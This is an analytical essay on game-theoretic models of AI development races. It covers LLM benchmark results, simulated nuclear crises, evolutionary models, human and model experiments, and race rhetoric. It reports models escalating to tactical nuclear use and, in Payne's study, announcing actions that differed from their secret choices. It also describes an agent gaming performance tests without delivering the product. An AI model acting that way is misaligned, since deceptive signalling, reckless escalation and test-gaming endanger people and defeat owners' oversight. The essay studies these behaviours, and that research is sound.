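The defense minister's choice about autonomous drones is one of 1,535 scenarios in the benchmark GT-HarmBench. Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 models, usually having each model play both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. The table shows how often they did so in three of the games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
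|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as theory predicts for a self-interested player, racing when racing was dominant and holding back when mutual restraint was an equilibrium. Claude Opus 4.5 held back even in the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is good for both sides if the rival also holds back, but an owner whose agent holds back against Grok would get the worst payoff. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A government choosing an AI adviser is therefore tempted to pick a tougher agent, as the owners are in Fershtman and Judd's model.

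Wording changed the results considerably. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time. Shuffling the order of the options lowered success in pure coordination games by more than 10 points.

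Telling the models that a trusted mediator had privately advised both sides raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Contracts and messages helped a little overall, but in the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. The models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. These interventions were only sentences in a prompt, so the results don't show whether a real mediator or contract would have the same effect.

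In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, each lasting many turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing.

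GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits the theory that a known last round removes the reason for restraint, although the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had made an already extreme choice worse.

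Other tests show much lower rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 8% to 23% of the time, but recommended using them less than 2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended use. Game length explains part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so an action that a model chose on 2% of turns would appear in about 28% of games. The rest may be due to the models' versions or the pressure of playing against an opponent that keeps escalating.

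In 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five attempts and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who wanted support for a particular policy might only have to ask again. Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The benchmark can't show whether this difference reflects bias or a reasonable response to the countries' different military positions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM.

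Such tests can show that a model is capable of recommending something dangerous and that small changes affect how often it does so, but not how likely a real government would be to follow the advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence the options that leaders see than to make the decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers, and their multiple-choice format left out actions such as consulting allies or asking for more information. A deployed system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its advice.

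### When the agent departs from its owner's aims

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners change their agents' goals on purpose, but an AI agent may also depart from its owner's aims by accident. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) identifies three points at which this can happen: when the owner works out what it wants, when it conveys this to the agent, and when the agent turns it into actions. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a failure in which the agent values a proxy score as well as the firm's profit. For example, an agent meant to produce software might use computing power to pass performance tests without delivering the product.

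In a race, an error of this kind can undo an owner's caution. Suppose speeding up would gain a firm 10 but cause it an expected harm of 12. The firm should hold back no matter what its rival does. But if its agent counts only three quarters of the harm, it weighs a gain of 10 against a harm of 9 and speeds up. The firm has an expected loss of 2, and its rival also suffers from the added danger. Making owners more afraid of a disaster won't prevent this unless their agents also weigh the danger correctly.

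The rival also has to guess whether the agent's owner intended the move. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that harmful behavior such as tacit collusion can arise without the owner requesting it or knowing about it. Suppose two firms use the grim trigger described earlier, and each firm's agent has a 1% chance per round of speeding up by mistake. There is then a 63% chance that a permanent race has begun by round 50. If the firms instead forgave occasional lapses, each could cheat now and then and blame its software. Fish and colleagues quote a US antitrust official who said "'The model did it' is not compliance" in reply to such excuses.

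Owners can limit the damage by delegating less. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating particular tasks to an imperfectly aligned agent can be rational if the agent is accurate or opens up better opportunities, but delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment. Competition discourages such limits, because a firm whose agents must wait for human approval may lose business to one whose agents act at once.

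## Do people and language models play race games as theory predicts?

Nearly all the models so far assume that actors work out their best choices. Companies and governments may instead imitate whoever seems to be doing well, and evolutionary game theory studies the results of such imitation. Han, Pereira and colleagues applied it to an AI race in *To regulate or not* (2019), and researchers have since run versions of that race with people and with language models.

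### Copying instead of calculating

In the model, two teams develop a technology over many rounds. In each round a team chooses Safe, which has a cost, or Unsafe, which is free and *s* times as fast. The teams share a small return each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that always plays Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it earned. If it plays Unsafe half the time, the probability is *p*/2.

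The simulated population usually has 100 teams, which race in pairs. From time to time, a team compares its average payoff with another team's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*β* × difference)).

If *β* is 0.1, a team has a 73% chance of copying a team that earned 10 more than it did, and a 27% chance of copying one that earned 10 less. Teams also try a strategy at random now and then.

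No team has to understand the game. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternatives against the current mix of players, so copying can favor one Nash equilibrium over another when there are several. If the prize far outweighs the returns from each round, the payoffs are simple. Let 1 be what each of two safe teams earns per round on average. Then R = 1, S is about 0, and

T = 2*s*(1 − *p*), P = *s*(1 − *p*).

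The 2 is there because a team that wins alone doesn't split the prize, and the *s* is there because an unsafe team finishes sooner and so earns more per round. With *s* = 1.5, the game changes as the risk of a setback rises.

| Setback risk *p* | T | R | P | S | Game | Copying favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
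| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Nash reasoning and copying lead to different results in the third row. Mutual safety is an equilibrium there, as in any stag hunt, but a safe team earns nothing when it meets an unsafe one, so copying spreads safety only if more than 82% of teams are already safe. At a risk of 0.9, the threshold is 18%.

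Han and colleagues divide short races into three regions. When *p* is below 1 − 1/*s* (0.33 here), unsafe play earns the teams more on average and spreads by copying. When *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*) (0.78), safe play earns them more and spreads without help. Between the two, safe play earns them more but unsafe play takes over, so they see a case for regulation in this region. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper limit rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. These comparisons count only what the teams earn, so unsafe play could be bad for everyone else even where it earns the teams more.

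Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race. A team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could sustain restraint by matching each other's speed, but their race had no finish line.

If the prize is far off, ordinary returns matter more and teams may take too little risk. With a return of 4 to share each round, a safety cost of 1 and no monitoring, unsafe play is better for the teams up to a setback risk of 0.5, but teams that reciprocate can suppress it once the risk reaches 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may then need encouragement. This conclusion partly reflects their payoffs, which assume that a reciprocating team faces no setback risk even while it copies an unsafe rival.

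### Sanctions, rewards and well-connected firms

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe team can also give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both teams, copying favors safety throughout the middle region, even though the sanctioning team loses as much speed as its rival. An unsafe team that meets only sanctioning rivals never reaches the prize.

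Rewards have to be more efficient. A team that speeds up a safe partner resists unsafe play above a risk of

1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3*s*),

where the gain and cost are the changes in the partner's speed and its own. If it gives up 1.5 to add 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. If the gain only equals the cost, nothing changes. Rewarding teams also stay rare, because safe teams that accept rewards without giving any earn more.

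When the risk is low, strong sanctions suppress even unsafe play that would have left the teams better off, while rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions once the risk is clearly high. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) similarly warns that unconditional sanctions can lead to over-regulation in some short races.

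In the models so far, every team was equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the teams on networks instead. Using a grid, where each team races its four neighbors, changed almost nothing. In short races, unsafe play was much less common on networks where a few hubs have very many links. Forcing the best-connected teams to play Safe reduced it further, because others copied them. In long races this could backfire, because making just the team in the largest hub permanently safe, out of 1,000 teams, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where faster development would have been better.

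Hubs are influential here because a team's score is its total over all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each score by the number of rivals, the benefit nearly disappeared. A company that sells in many markets earns more in total, so using total scores is plausible for firms. It is less clear what the links between states would represent.

### A hundred copiers or a handful of labs

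Only a few states and companies are competing to build the most advanced AI, and in small groups copying rewards beating one's rivals more than doing well. By the formulas in *To regulate or not*, copying starts to favor safety when the risk of a setback reaches 0.78 with 100 teams, 0.81 with ten, 0.85 with five and 0.90 with three. With two teams, it favors safety only if a setback is practically certain, because each team can compare itself only with the other, and the unsafe one has just won.

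Copying also requires similar past races whose results are visible. A government can't observe a hundred earlier races to superintelligence and adopt the approach that worked best. If the first such race ended in catastrophe, there might be nobody left to learn from it. The model seems better suited to contests that recur among many firms, such as drug development, which Han and colleagues give as another application. For a race between two governments, it is more useful for understanding how habits of caution might spread beforehand than for understanding the decisive choice.

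### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis.

Each participant ran a company and played against one other person. In each round, they chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. A player earned 1 if both played Safe, 2 if both played Unsafe, 2.4 for Unsafe against Safe and 0.6 for Safe against Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100, worth £2, and tied players split it.

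Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum probability, which was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The expected totals for players who stick to one choice are as follows.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
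| 0.1 | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

A player can beat a rival who always plays Safe by playing Unsafe once to gain a half-step lead, then playing Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race, this brings a setback risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is at its highest value, 0.9. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium when players can respond to each other. With strong copying, the evolutionary model predicts almost universal unsafe play when the maximum risk is 0.1 or 0.6. It predicts almost none at 0.9, because the winning strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's moves.

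People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 0.9 as at 0.6, although the model predicts that unsafe play falls sharply over this range. From the second round on, they chose it 64.0% of the time at 0.1, 55.8% at 0.6 and 56.4% at 0.9. The comparison between 0.6 and 0.9 is the cleanest test in the study. Domingos and Han had preregistered it, meaning that they committed to it publicly before collecting the data. They expected more caution at 0.9 but found no difference.

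The higher rate at 0.1 is weaker evidence. Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the earlier results, and the difference is barely significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 0.1 group and 23% of the 0.6 group. The difference in rates was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other traits.

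The rival's last move mattered much more than the risk. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. For example, if the chance was 50% after a safe move, it would be about 70% after an unsafe one. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their play.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, each further step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates instead suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. But unsafe moves also put players ahead, so reckless players tend to lead, which could hide a real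 effect of falling behind. Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance. The results give limited support to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's prediction that followers gamble.

Domingos and Han could roughly reproduce the pattern of unsafe play by assuming very weak copying and frequent random changes of strategy. This gives the model little support. If players chose at random among its four strategies, the model would predict unsafe play 50% of the time at every risk level, so adding noise moves any prediction toward what people did.

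The stakes were small. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. It does let researchers test whether people respond to risk, position and a rival's moves when the rules are known, which they can't do with real AI labs.

### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The next table shows the results by risk level where the study reports them. The figures for people leave out the first round.

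| Rate of unsafe play at a maximum risk of | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong copying | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, which people hardly did. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It almost always played Unsafe at a risk of 0.1 and almost never at 0.9. Its overall rate implies that it was also mostly safe at 0.6, where the evolutionary model predicts mostly unsafe play. At that risk, two players who are always safe have an expected payoff of 59 each, compared with about 27 if both are always unsafe, so departing from the prediction led to a much higher payoff as long as the other player did the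 same.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but averages don't show how differently people play. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano played 95% of its races in three of them and Claude Opus 5 played all of its races in two. The study uses "extreme policies" to mean that each model sticks to a narrow range of behavior, often near one end of the scale.

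Some of that contrast is unsurprising, because sampling one model repeatedly is more like testing one person many times than testing 340 people. It could still matter if many firms relied on the same model, because their decisions might vary less than those of human managers, and the firms could all be reckless or cautious together.

Instructions also affected how the models played far more than temperament affected how people played. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so an owner could produce almost any result with a sentence in the prompt.

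Theory predicts that unsafe play spreads more easily in races with more companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily, but this is a poor test of the theory because the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of companies. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), while position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

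It is also uncertain how well the players understood the game. The researchers tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It never played Unsafe in one framing, at any risk level, but did so up to a third of the time in other framings with identical rules. The seven main models may understand the game better, but the researchers report no such test for them. As with the crisis simulations described earlier, the results apply to particular models with particular prompts.

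### A setback that only the racer suffers

None of these games includes the shared disaster that is central to most AI race models. An unsafe player risks its own earnings, and in the experiments a player who finishes behind risks nothing. The main harm to the rival is losing the race.

Han and colleagues also tested a setback that wipes out the rival's earnings as well, and found that it left the boundaries for short races unchanged. This is because a safe team that has lost a short race has almost no earnings left to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity is at its maximum, because losing is already as bad as a disaster.

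A disaster that is worse than defeat would change the results. Suppose that it reduced each team's payoff by a further 9, where two safe teams earn 1 each, and that two unsafe teams were no more likely to cause it than one. With *s* = 1.5, safety would be better but unsafe play would spread at risks of about 5% to 26%, instead of 33% to 78%. Safety would then spread by itself at much lower risks, but some risks that seem worth taking in the original model would no longer be. People might also behave differently if their unsafe choices could ruin someone else, but these experiments don't show whether they would.

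### Experts playing states and companies

Role-play exercises can include shared disasters, along with spying, treaties and war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play, two as states and two as technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose up to two policy actions. These can be almost anything, and teams may keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens. The teams can win separately, but under some conditions everyone loses.

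At least 39 of the sessions included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Several patterns recurred. Companies stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, which fits the theory of preventive war better than RAND's view that such attacks are unlikely. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but agreements were hard to trust and deception was common.

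Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most frequent events. Most of the race models above leave it out. Open-ended exercises are good at revealing such omissions because players can make moves that a modeler never thought to include.

Such an exercise can't show how likely those moves are in reality. The same three people helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge could push the stories in particular directions. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so many of the findings rely on memory. The participants came largely from circles already interested in AI risk, and they may have played out a race that ends in conflict because they expected one.

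## Which assumptions do the conclusions depend on?

Many of the race models above assume a finish line and a lasting prize. But coming first may not be worth much if followers can soon match the leader. Theft was common in Intelligence Rising, and real AI developers also copy one another.

### How long does a lead last?

In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, coming first was worth 8 more than coming second, so a country gained *G* = 1.6 by accelerating. If 8 is the value of a permanent advantage to a country that discounts the future at 10% a year, then a shorter lead is worth less.

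| How long the lead lasts | Extra value of coming first | Gain from accelerating, *G* |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 5.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 years | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| 1 year | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 4 months | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If acceleration causes a shared loss of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the lead lasts at least about ten years. With a four-month lead, it is a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it sees even a 5% chance that its rival will too.

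Some recent leads have been that short. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said little about its methods, but that the release showed rivals the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Anthropic has since accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

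The effect of a leader slowing down also depends on whether followers copy its discoveries. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower keeps its own speed until it catches up. If followers instead depend on the leader's discoveries, they slow down when it does, so a leader that slows down alone gives up less of its lead and reduces the danger more.

Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson note that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, partly because their manufacturing skills are hard to copy. AI that improves itself could also extend a lead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to limit this effect, but METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, which makes their expectation less certain.

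Even a short lead could become permanent if the winner used it to disable its rivals. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win an AI arms race permanently only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A model in which the prize is a lasting military advantage therefore depends on assumptions about what the winner would be willing to do, as well as about the technology.

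On another view, most of the value of AI comes from using it widely. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to bring measurable gains in productivity. A country could then benefit greatly from AI that somebody else invented. In the RAND model, the payoff from coming second would approach the payoff from coming first. If the payoff from coming second became larger, because the second country avoided the first one's mistakes, *G* would be negative and holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

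Competition over use can still be fierce, but it rewards different policies. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A government with that aim has reason to sell chips to China, whereas one racing China to AGI has reason to withhold them.

### Does safety slow a developer down?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution reduces a team's chance of winning. But customers also want reliable products, so safety work may win back part of the speed it costs. If it wins back a fraction *b*, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose

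*s* = *μ*/(*en*(1 − *b*)).

In the earlier example with two teams, the 25% risk of disaster falls to zero once safety work recovers a quarter of the lost speed. This is encouraging for precautions that customers notice, such as stopping a system from inventing facts. It is less encouraging for protection against a rare disaster, because a product without that protection may sell just as well until the disaster happens.

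Abraham and colleagues suggest that rushing might also slow a developer down by causing small accidents and a public backlash. If this raised the slower country's chance of coming first from 30% to 45%, *G* would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 1 would become a stag hunt.

Advocates of racing also object that safety research needs advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why it might: researchers learn more by studying capable systems, and those systems can do some of the research. They reply that a race leaves less time for this research at each level of capability.

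Suppose researchers do 1 unit of safety work a year with today's AI, and each new level of capability doubles their output. If a new level arrives every year, they have done 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units by the time they face the fifth level. If a new level arrives every six months, they have done only 7.5. The faster schedule halves the work done before each level, however much the AI helps. It produces more safety work by a given date, with 127.5 units after four years instead of 15, but by then researchers face the ninth level instead of the fifth. Racing to improve safety therefore makes sense mainly if the danger will arrive on a fixed date, for instance because a careless rival will finish then whatever anyone else does.

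At least one senior official treats the trade-off as real and accepts it. According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Who suffers from a disaster?

Most of the models assume that a disaster harms every actor equally. This is plausible for losing control of a superintelligence, which would probably harm everyone. It is less plausible for misuse or war, both of which Abraham and colleagues include in the single harm that all actors share in their model. They acknowledge that one country might be better than another at shifting the risks onto others.

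Unequal harm can start a race that equal harm would prevent. In the first example of two firms, each firm's decision to speed up caused an expected harm of 6 to each firm. If speeding up gains a firm only 5, both hold back. But suppose the total harm is still 12, with 2 falling on firm A and 10 on firm B, whichever firm speeds up. A then gains 5 − 2 = 3 by speeding up, while B would lose 5. A therefore speeds up alone, and B ends at −10.

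Better information about the danger wouldn't help, because A already understands it. B would have to pay A more than 3 to stop, or a regulator would have to charge A for the harm to B. Countries without advanced AI projects are in B's position, and the two-country models leave them out.

### Who decides for a country?

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. But firms and officials in the same country want different things. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in the United States, Anthropic has called for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia has called the controls "misguided". Biden administration officials worried that AGI might arrive suddenly, but Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea that it was imminent. In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they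 want to build AGI, but the government has not made it a priority.

A government might sincerely promise restraint and fail to deliver it. If each of its labs independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 59% with five labs and 48% with seven. In the RAND stag hunt with a shared cost of 3, a country had to be about 53% sure of its rival's restraint to restrain itself, so it would race against a government with seven labs.

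Companies also influence what governments want. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded their website and later joined Greg Brockman of OpenAI in launching a political fund that raised more than $100 million. In the same stag hunt, a country loses 1.4 by racing alone. If its government also counted a fifth of its companies' private gains, it would race whenever those gains exceeded 7.

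Domestic politics can push a leader to race, but voters, legislators or a company's own staff may also stop a leader who wants to. Treating each country as a single decision-maker can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and it leaves out who would have to agree to a slowdown.

### When actors disagree, or can only guess

Disagreement about risk usually makes restraint harder, because the least worried actor may go ahead. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Real developers read the same research, so their mistakes would overlap and the chance would rise more slowly with the number of developers.

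But disagreement about the prize can prevent a race. A government that doubts AGI is near, or doubts that it would bring dominance, has less reason to hurry. If both governments came to believe strongly in superintelligence, they might race even though they agreed it was dangerous, because both would also expect it to bring dominance.

The numbers in these models are mostly judgments. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. Since forecasts of timing can change this much in three years, estimates of how bad a disaster would be, or how good winning would be, deserve at least as much caution as those forecasts.

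James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't provide an estimate of it.

In the RAND model, modest uncertainty about the inputs is enough to leave unclear whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If coming first is worth between 4 and 16 more than coming second, and the slower country has a 20% to 40% chance of coming first, *G* could be anything from 0.4 to 4.8. A shared cost of 2 falls within that range, so the game could be either one. The result depends on inputs that nobody has measured, as it does with Gan's estimates of the prize.

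### Are the United States and China pursuing the same goal?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI governance, argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

China's published plans support him. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh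 and Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent.

This evidence has limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal debates are opaque, so scholars must infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. The sources are also less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the essay in The Wire China and the paper behind Transformer's article, and his work is cited by Rendall and colleagues and by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The historian Ferguson (2026) disagrees and sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

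American aims are mixed as well. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan declares a race for "global dominance", and in September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration has also loosened limits on chip sales to China, which fits poorly with those statements.

The RAND model gives a more hopeful result if the two countries have different goals. Suppose coming first is worth 8 more than coming second to the United States, but only 2 more to China, with a shared cost of 1. China's *G* is then 0.4, and China would match the United States, whether it held back or accelerated. When both choose at once, the United States accelerates, so China does too, and the United States gets 5. If the United States could visibly commit to restraint first, China would also hold back, and the United States would get 6. With identical goals, China would accelerate even if the United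 States held back, and the United States would get 3.4.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does less to weaken models of competition between firms, because he agrees that American companies are racing. The mistake may be applying those models to governments. The Bennett School's essay likewise warns against treating competition between nations as a corporate battle for market share.

### Can talk of a race start one?

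Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. In game-theoretic terms, talk of a decisive advantage could be dangerous because it can raise a rival's estimate of the prize and can make the rival doubt that others will hold back.

The doubt matters most in a stag hunt. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will hold back. American officials might talk about a race because they are running one, or to win votes or budgets. If 90% of racing governments and 60% of restrained ones would talk this way, hearing such talk lowers China's estimate to 50%. That is below the 53% required for restraint in the RAND stag hunt, so China races. This weak evidence is enough to change China's choice because its initial estimate was already close to the threshold.

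*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the concern that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race will take greater risks. Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led to talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sharp fall in American technology shares, but later analysis suggested that simple extrapolation would have predicted the model's performance.

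Some people who promote the idea of an AI race stand to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Standing to gain from a claim doesn't make it false, though, and people who want international cooperation have their own reasons to play down the rivalry.

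There is much less evidence that talk of a race has changed what China does. When the American AI action plan came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about a race made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one remark, and it concerns domestic debate more than the pace of research. Export controls may have done more than rhetoric to convince Beijing that it faces a contest.

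Models can contribute to talk of an AI race, especially when a summary reports a prisoner's dilemma without the conditions that produce it. They can also weaken such talk when they are used to argue against racing, as Katzke and Futerman did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also used a game to argue against racing, and warn that it may convince an opponent to race too.

### What can a simple model show?

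Abraham and colleagues say that a model with only a few parameters can help policymakers separate the risks of the technology itself from those that come from incentives, which cooperation might reduce. They don't claim to forecast what governments will do, but their inequality shows which facts to look for, such as how much better first place is than second and how much acceleration improves a country's odds.

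The paper calls its model mathematically neutral, which is true only in a narrow sense. The algebra doesn't favor either side of the debate, but the assumptions exclude some games in advance. For instance, assuming that a second racer adds no danger excludes games in which it does. A better defense would be that the main qualitative results hold when modelers change such assumptions, but several of those results don't.

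| Result | Models in which it holds | Models in which it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More enmity never lowers the danger | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Stafford, Trager and Dafoe | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model |
| A smaller prize makes restraint easier | Abraham and colleagues; Roussel and colleagues; Gan | Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing deal |
| More rivals raise the danger | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | Polborn |
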